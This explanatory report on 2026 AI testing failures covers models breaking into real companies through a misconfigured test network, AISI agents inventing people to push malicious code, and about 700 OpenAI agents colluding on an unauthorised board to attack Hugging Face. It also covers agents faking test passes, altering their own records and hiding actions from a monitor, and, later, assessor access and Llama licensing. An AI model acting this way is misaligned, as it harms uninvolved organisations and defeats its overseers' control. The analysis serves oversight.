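Gemini broke into three companies in May. Google told the companies but said nothing publicly until September 18, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report of the break-ins. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google hadn't thought the incidents warranted disclosure, because they did no harm and the model stopped once it identified the services as real. Google's account gives the public some evidence of the model's restraint,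 but no evidence that the test environment worked, because the model stopped only after getting in.

| Developer | Model | Organisations broken into | Did a clash of names play a part? | What the model did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | One | Yes | Carried on |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | One, through the package | No | Decided that it was in a simulation |
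| Anthropic | Unreleased research model | One | No | Stopped |
| OpenAI | Not named | One | Yes | Not stated |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | One | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google | An older Gemini model | Three | Yes, directly in one case and through web searches in two | Stopped, according to Google |

In August, before Google's case was public, Irregular stated that its customers' disclosures all referred to one underlying issue, that this issue came from a single test scenario, and that the incidents were "not materially separate". The disclosures do share one issue if Irregular meant the open connection, which appears in every developer's account. But the claim of a single scenario conflicts with Anthropic's published account, in which each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular's post examines only the clash of names, which explains neither the PyPI package nor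 the scan of 9,000 targets.

OpenAI's account fits the single scenario well. Google's also fits, since its other two break-ins happened when Gemini searched the web for the fictional company's name and found other companies' passwords in public repositories. Meta's account is too short to check against the scenario. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that Irregular told Reuters Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, but Anthropic had described three different cases.

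Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rightly objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause doesn't make several incidents into one. Irregular has not given a total number of victims. Counting each developer's victims separately gives eight, but the true number is probably lower because several models seem to have attacked the same domain. Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" before publishing. That is hard to reconcile with Google's silence, since Irregular says it told every affected laboratory in late July.

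### A description mistaken for a check

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Its prompt told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and OpenAI's models received the same assurance. That statement reflected its writer's belief about the network and did nothing to block access. The same statement in a contract might help a customer recover its losses, but it would be no better evidence that the network was closed. A developer who finds it in the contract, the task description and the prompt may be wrongly reassured, because the same mistake could appear in all three.

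The testers also could not learn much from runs in which nothing went wrong. A model that has been told it has no connection has little reason to try to use one. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a thousand runs on an open network would have a 90% chance of passing without incident, so they would be weak evidence that the network was closed. Successfully loading a single outside web page would have proved that it was open.

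The false instruction also makes the models' conduct hard to interpret. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had orders to attack and a reason to think that everything within reach was part of the exercise. This defence is fair for the early steps in each run, but weaker for Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real. It did not stop in any of them, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the challenge.

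Mythos 5 is a harder case. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026. A model that can finish its task only if the target is fictional may accept poor evidence that it is, so we can't treat its stated belief as unbiased evidence of what it knew.

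These runs are therefore weak evidence about whether a model would attack a real company. A model that breaks in because it was told that nothing in the test is real might refuse if told that the target is real, and one that stops after finding clues in one run might miss them in the next. Anthropic notes that only the newest of its three models stopped, but warns that three incidents in different scenarios are not a controlled comparison. The break-ins also reveal little about skill. Irregular says the domain in the name clash lacked several common protections and that most frontier models could exploit it easily.

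### The UK institute's live-internet runs

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. In late July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, on two simulated networks. The agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs.

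In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages can't be treated as each model's rate of misbehaviour, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. The other five models had no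 incidents in 44 runs, or about nine runs each if AISI divided them evenly. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a one in eight chance of completing nine independent runs without an incident.

Unlike a sealed test, a test with live internet access can measure a model's ability with the resources a real attacker would have, and can reveal that a model will deceive strangers to finish a task when nobody has told it to. Irregular gives the first of these as its reason for thinking that controlled internet access is sometimes necessary. AISI's results are easier to interpret than Irregular's because AISI knew what its agents could reach, though it still can't say when they understood that they were dealing with real people.

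The risk falls on people who never agreed to take part. With the network open and the classifiers off, their protection depended mostly on how the models behaved. AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they must not do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but AISI's general security monitoring didn't flag it until July 28. Staff then contained it within about an hour.

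AISI had accepted this trade-off for weaker models, and it admits in its report that it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. Tighter limits would preserve much of the realism. Agents that need to download tools can be limited to a short list of sites that supply them. In tests of whether agents will manipulate people, staff or simulated users can play the strangers.

### What a minimal check would include

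Irregular's fault would have been easy to find. Before each run, a tester can start a program on the machine the model will use, try to reach several outside addresses by every available route, and cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. Anthropic lists such checks among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. Testers have to repeat the check whenever the configuration changes, and it wouldn't have revealed the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package server.

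The tester should also keep a record of each run. A commentary in SC Media proposes a dated entry listing the environment version, the network rules actually in force, the targets, and the model and safeguards used. It also proposes two contract terms. One would require the testing firm to tell a customer about any serious fault later found in an environment the customer had used, even if someone else's test revealed it. The other would let the customer ask which of its old runs were affected. In the Irregular case, the other laboratories learned of the fault only after Anthropic had searched its own transcripts. Developers have good reason to want such terms because they will have to answer for the test. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's sandboxing and its rules for reducing safeguards, although the misconfigured environment was Irregular's.

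Irregular has gone furthest in restricting internet access. Semafor reported that the firm had cut it off entirely for the models it tests. Irregular also planned to document each test's set-up with its customers and to recheck scenarios before every run, partly to catch newly registered domains that match its fictional names. Woodward noted that rechecking for new domains helps only if the real domain appeared after Irregular had designed the test, and Irregular hasn't said whether it did. Without internet access, a fictional name that matches a real domain would do no harm.

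AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each test. In an open letter, 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask for a similar default. They want organisations to start by disconnecting any model that can carry out cyberattacks, and to record and publish containment failures, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

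On October 16, the US agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cyber defence (NIST, NSA and CISA) published voluntary advice titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It recommends limiting agents to a strict list of network destinations where possible, sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, stating the task's limits in the agent's instructions, and testing the controls before use. After an incident, operators should confirm that the network limits work before restarting the agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also ask organisations to report "near-misses" to the government. Their definition of the term would probably cover an open connection that no agent had yet used.

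The customer's right to be told about problems has had less support. OpenAI promised in August to review its outside testing, including how partners notify it of incidents, and Anthropic promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. Neither statement, nor Irregular's own, commits a testing firm to trace a customer's old runs when it finds a fault.

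## The outside investigation of OpenAI and the auditors who followed

In late July 2026, about a week after it disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders study how its agents had behaved. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, who was working for METR on contract. They published their results on August 26 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

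Wijk and colleagues' work was closer to an accident investigation than the outside review of DeepMind's safety case was, because they studied raw records of what the agents wrote and did rather than a published argument. They could report only on what their agreement with OpenAI allowed them to examine.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test, ExploitGym, had contributed to the misconduct. The first six resemble questions that METR had recently proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. A company under criticism would rather blame the test than its models, but the question was fair, and the investigators concluded that ExploitGym had contributed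 to the misconduct.

OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can make an attack look more popular among the agents than it was, because it may leave out those that used the message board but didn't join the attack. The investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts and noted the set's gaps in their drafts. OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. On the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, meant to include the agents that had used the main message board.

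The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and private reasoning of one agent, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records. The investigators couldn't run the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so they couldn't test whether, for example, a clearer instruction would have stopped its agents.

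### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way quickly joined it. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of the research model and 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. The investigators think the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached, even with a very long time.

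The investigation also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could fake a pass, rather than to find its answers, as had first seemed to be the case (Wijk and colleagues). Many were already confident that their own tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no real solution to steal. The agents realised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the others. This is stronger evidence against a "will not" claim than the break-ins from Irregular's open network, where the prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation.

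In discussing ExploitGym's part in the misconduct, Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. That is well above the 22% of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, possibly because OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag, so a model could get credit for a task that was impossible to solve as intended.

### What the agreement left out

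The seven questions left out much of what a customer or regulator would want to know about OpenAI itself. The investigators did not assess the company's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. The investigation also excluded the agents' break-in to OpenAI's systems, which continued after July 13, and the message boards that agents had used in training since May. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the investigation's scope.

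The period under investigation includes June 27, when OpenAI's staff saw what the agents were doing and let the run continue. The investigators did not judge that decision because their questions were about the agents. They saw only one transcript from the ten days before July 6, and otherwise relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

The table compares statements that people have made about the breach with what the investigators could support.

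| Public statement | Does the investigation support it? |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Yes |
| The agents were looking for the test's answers | Only in part: they mainly wanted to know how the scoring worked |
| The main attacker was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release | Yes, though OpenAI told the investigators what the model was for, and a released model took part too |
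| The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers | Out of scope, as was the full extent of the security compromise |
| OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes | Out of scope |
| OpenAI's new monitoring would have caught the escape in time | Out of scope |
| Attacks nearly disappear when models get the instructions and software that ship with Codex | Out of scope: the claim comes from OpenAI's own experiments |

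OpenAI's repairs may be excellent, and California's attorney general may be right about the missed warnings, but both questions were outside the investigation's scope, so neither side can cite the investigators as confirmation. Readers are probably more likely to be misled in OpenAI's favor, because those who hear that outsiders spent six days at the company may assume that they inspected the repairs.

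### How reliable the findings are

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't see the removed material, but they know that the investigators, who did see it, don't think it would change the result.

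The investigators say they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. A reader can reasonably accept those claims and still suspect that the worry softened the report's tone.

To check whether the records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts were missing small pieces. Gaps of that size would hardly change the figure of 1,200 agents, but they could hide a rare and serious act by one agent. About 7% of the transcripts were also unreliable in places because agents had altered the record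 of their own actions, apparently as small experiments.

A bigger weakness is that three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The copies left a large amount of data out of one early chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Their analysis also tended to take the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change an innocent description, and the summary did not make the deception clear.

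GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. The findings about motive depend most on the tools' judgement, because somebody has to choose which passages of reasoning to quote and interpret them. The count of agents on the board depends much less on that judgement, since a simple text search can find most of them.

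### Two other METR assessments

METR had assessed four companies before the incident, in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 19, 2026. Wijk and colleagues cite the report's findings that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks, and that their judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human experts. The events of July are consistent with both findings. The agents that did most to break the rules had impossible tasks, and the investigators had trouble with their own AI tools. When METR published the report, OpenAI was only beginning to see the behaviour that led to the breach. The research model was still in training during the weeks that followed, so an assessment of the models available that spring could not have shown that it was safe.

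A second METR exercise, on different terms, overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

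OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. They also assessed the monitoring as it stood on July 21 or earlier, so their findings don't show how well the expanded system announced in August works.

These researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report. In October the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The public therefore learned less from this exercise than from the Hugging Face investigation, even though the researchers had deep access to OpenAI's systems. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

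### The November agreements

On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its employees. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research as the four organisations that would begin this work.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on another assessment of monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

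Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The work starts in early December and lasts six weeks, under terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that an internal model like the one that led the July attack was dangerous, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public.

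Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. It will monitor training runs and help OpenAI's researchers correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for those researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. It may be useful, but it's further from an audit than the other three.

OpenAI also connects the programme with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying it agreed in the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord is not legally enforceable, so it gives assessors no right to enter the company or see its documents, and each assessor still has to negotiate access with OpenAI.

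### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, will start from four claims instead of a set of tasks and look for evidence that bears on each. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether:

1. training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' controls;
2. strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out attempts at subversion;
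3. models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them;
4. the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

An advantage of this approach is that evidence could refute its claims. One confirmed attempt in the company's records would refute the third claim, however well the model had scored on tests. The approach also makes explicit that the second and third claims rely partly on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, a search of the records that found nothing would prove much less.

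OpenAI's records from before the breach would have counted against at least the first claim, because training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. Someone would also have to decide whether the agents' unauthorised message boards amounted to subversion. Apollo would need to define subversion before looking at the evidence, because a narrow definition would make all four claims easier to defend.

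Apollo Research has also argued that tests of a finished model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming. It wants outsiders to examine the training run, including intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it received and the developer's response to warning signs. In a May article, Apollo Research (2026) cited models' ability to recognise tests as another reason for deeper access.

The July breach supports this argument. A check before release would not have caught the failure, because the main model was never due for release and caused the damage during internal testing. More hacking tests of the same kind would have given its agents more chances to escape. The training records, however, contained signs of trouble two months earlier.

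However, OpenAI's staff saw some of those signs and did not act on them effectively. An outside assessor would have helped only by recognising what the signs meant and getting the attention of somebody who could stop the tests. Transluce's agreement does let its staff take concerns directly to the board's safety committee, but that committee would still have had to act within weeks, on evidence that OpenAI's own security staff had considered compatible with continuing the run.

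### Access and independence

The November agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than his pledge of "employee level" access, and Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In HeadTopics' copy of the NPR story, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor who wanted to know why the news from May never reached OpenAI's leaders would look at those messages first.

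OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, which is some evidence for the second claim. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a first step but says that it doesn't keep Altman's promise. He also points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, and he considers checking this an embedded evaluator's main job.

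Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI can approve the assessment teams' members and choose which of its staff they may speak to. It also calls the Hugging Face investigation incomplete, because the investigators had only six days and relied on AI tools.

The complaint about completeness is fair, and the investigators make much the same point. But their independence depends on who controls their conclusions, not on how much they could see. Transluce has editorial control of its report and has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. Assessors with limited access can still report honestly what they couldn't examine. OpenAI's power to approve Transluce's staff is a better reason to doubt the investigators' independence. Transluce says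 OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are sensible, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if OpenAI used them to exclude a harsh critic.

### Payment and publication

METR and Transluce both refuse payment from OpenAI for their assessments, although each accepts the computing power it needs. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in an evaluation of it. These rules remove an obvious reason to please the company. But an unpaid assessor still needs to be invited back, and the Hugging Face investigators admit that concern about future invitations influenced their drafting. A paid auditor with a legal right of entry might find it easier to offend the company than an unpaid assessor who must be invited.

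OpenAI has legitimate reasons to limit what assessors publish. Its unreleased models are commercially valuable, and The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. A detailed public account of how to hide from a monitor would also help anyone trying to do so.

Apollo's terms deal with this better than those of the summer's monitoring review. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, so the public will know when evidence is missing, even though it can't check that evidence. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property.

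### The dismissed researchers

Assessors learn a lot from employees. The Hugging Face investigators thanked the nine OpenAI researchers who answered their questions, and these conversations helped them understand how the company had selected its transcripts. OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with that investigation. Mowshowitz says the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and he takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

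A company that admits outsiders needs enforceable rules about what its staff may tell them. Without such rules, it would have good reason not to let anyone in. Even if the three employees did break a rule, their dismissals may make others afraid to speak, because employees can't always tell beforehand whether they are allowed to share a worrying piece of information. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing.

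All three researchers have criticised the November terms, saying they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it doesn't want outsiders to see. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

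Apollo's agreement shows why employees might hesitate. If someone who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but an employee who wants to raise a concern privately can't rely on that. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

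## Llama's use restrictions and the EU exemption for open models

OpenAI and its assessors know who is bound by their agreement, and either side could sue the other for breaking it. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a licence usually doesn't know who has accepted the terms, and Meta was in that position when it banned military use of its Llama models. The European Union's AI Act has since given licences a second role, because a developer that releases a model under an open licence may owe the authorities less evidence about it.

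### How a use restriction works

Copyright normally forbids people to copy or alter a work without the owner's permission, and a licence grants that permission on conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user who breaks the conditions may fall outside the licence. That user is then in the same position as someone who never had permission, and the owner can sue, but the user's copy of the model still works as before.

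A ban on some use can therefore prevent harm only by influencing what the user decides to do. If the user would otherwise ignore it, four conditions have to hold:

1. The ban binds the user in law.
2. The owner finds out about the breach.
3. A court with power over the user will hear the claim.
4. The user fears the penalty enough to give up the forbidden use.

The first condition is less certain for model weights than for ordinary software. Courts accept that copyright covers source code. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), there is no settled precedent for weights, but they are less likely to qualify for copyright because it requires a human author. Without copyright, the owner has to rely on contract, which ordinarily binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who copies the weights from a colleague's hard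 drive may never have agreed to the contract.

A user who breaches the licence pays only if the owner detects the breach and then wins a claim, so the two chances multiply. If the owner notices one breach in ten, and a court can reach one in ten of the people responsible, a user has a 1% chance of paying. The penalty would then have to be more than a hundred times the value of the forbidden use for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. Many users obey licences without working this out, but they are not the main concern when judging safety.

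### Llama and China's army

Llama's terms prohibited its use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and for developing weapons. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters investigation, described a June 2024 paper in which six Chinese researchers reported building a military tool called ChatBIT on Llama. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue, and intended ChatBIT to process intelligence and support operational decisions.

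Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers didn't say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the training data "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what training on it had achieved. The case is good evidence that the ban failed to stop a forbidden use, though it does little to show that the use did any harm.

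Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But none of the four conditions clearly held. It is not certain which of Meta's licence texts applied. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 as the base model but give its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B. The breach became public because the researchers published a paper about it, so a secret project might never have come to light. An American court could have ruled against them but would have struggled to enforce the ruling in China. Their employers do military research, so breaching Meta's policy was unlikely to hurt their careers.

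On November 4, 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. This was consistent with its answer about China, because Meta can allow one country's military to use Llama and forbid another's. But it showed that Meta could change the ban at will, so the ban did not guarantee that Llama would be kept out of military work. The ban had also worked unevenly, since American contractors had good reason to wait for Meta's permission, while the researchers in China had gone ahead without it.

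*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the Llama case as a sign that licence terms are often hard to enforce. It concludes that governments should worry more about who can obtain the weights than about what the licence forbids.

### How often people drop the terms

The researchers in China probably knew whose model they were using. Many other users receive a model third or fourth hand, and a use restriction can influence them only if somebody has passed it on, as licences with such restrictions commonly require. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of models and their fine-tuned versions across 320,065 pairs on Hugging Face. The licence differed in 15% of the pairs, or about 48,000, and most changes were from restrictive licences to more open ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires people to pass its terms on, yet the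 licences that most often replaced it were Apache 2.0 and MIT, which contain no use restrictions.

The losses look much greater when developers build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into 136,375 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found about 362,000 links between a model and a licensed project, and judged that 35.5% of these broke the model's licence. In 85% of the breaches, a project with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific licence, which often restricts use. Only 0.4% of the projects that used such models kept an AI-specific licence.

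The 35.5% rate depends heavily on what counts as a breach. It fell to 3.2% when the researchers applied the EU's own compatibility rules, and to 1.1% under the rules from an earlier study. They argue, fairly, that these rules were designed for ordinary software and don't account for the duty to carry use restrictions forward. But a program that only downloads Llama when somebody runs it does not distribute Llama, and an MIT licence on the program's own code doesn't extend to the model. Some of the 128,568 supposed breaches may involve such programs. Choosing a different licence would have resolved 86% of all the supposed breaches, which suggests that most developers were careless rather than defiant.

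People often fail to meet even simple licence terms. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of models labelled with a permissive licence didn't include the licence's text. Among applications using models that had both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. If people so rarely keep a copyright notice, they are unlikely to take more care with a list of forbidden uses.

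People who receive a model without its licence terms aren't free of those terms. If copyright covers the weights, a user without a valid licence has fewer rights than one who follows the licence. But a ban on certain uses can't influence someone who has never seen it. All three studies measure missing licence terms, and none examined whether people used the models for forbidden purposes.

### Where restrictions do work

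Use restrictions have more effect on established companies. *Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 briefing by the law firm Cooley for companies considering open-weight models, calls the licence "the threshold issue" and puts reviewing it first on a checklist. A company has a known address, assets to lose and customers who may ask about its compliance, so the last three of the four conditions usually hold. A restriction can reduce the harm from badly judged products by stopping a company from selling one that its lawyers would otherwise have approved.

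Sites that host models are also easy to find. If somebody uploads a version of Llama advertised for a forbidden use, Meta can point to the breach and ask the site to remove the model. People who had already downloaded it would keep their copies, but the model would be harder for others to find. A developer that had used the MIT License could still ask for removal, but it would have no use restriction to cite. A court ruling that weights have no copyright would also weaken such requests, though a site could still enforce its own rules.

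Even if everyone obeyed Llama's use restrictions, they would cover only Llama. McDuff and colleagues list Mistral's models, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi among the prominent families with open-source licences and no use restrictions. Someone deterred by Llama's terms could download one of those instead. Meta's models would then not be involved, but the harm might still occur.

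### Meta's terms now

Meta dropped use restrictions for its next family of small open models. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 on August 10. Competition seems to have been part of the reason. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay that day criticising US "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, welcoming a "true open source licence without any commercial restrictions". She added that the model isn't fully open source, because Meta released the weights but not the training data or code.

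An army that uses Glimmer to process intelligence does not breach the model's licence. Judging by ChatBIT, dropping the ban on military use makes little difference to armies that would have ignored it anyway. The change matters more for companies, because Meta can no longer hold them to a list of forbidden uses.

Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters, has stricter commercial terms. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* explains that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement before it sells API access to the model. Cloud companies will probably comply, since Meta can easily see who is selling its model. The requirement protects Meta's revenue but doesn't limit what customers do with the model.

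### What the EU waives for open models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025. They fall on the provider, normally whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) waive some of these duties for a model released under a "free and open-source licence", unless the model poses systemic risk.

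| Duty | Article | Open licence, no systemic risk | Open licence, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, covering training, testing and evaluation results | 53(1)(a) | Waived | Owed |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | Waived | Owed |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | 53(1)(c) | Owed | Owed |
| Publish a summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) | Owed | Owed |
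| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | 54 | Waived | Owed |
| Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | 52 and 55 | Does not apply | Owed |

The first row matters most for safety because the developer of a qualifying model doesn't have to keep a record of its testing methods and results for regulators to request. The developer must still publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

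### Which licences qualify

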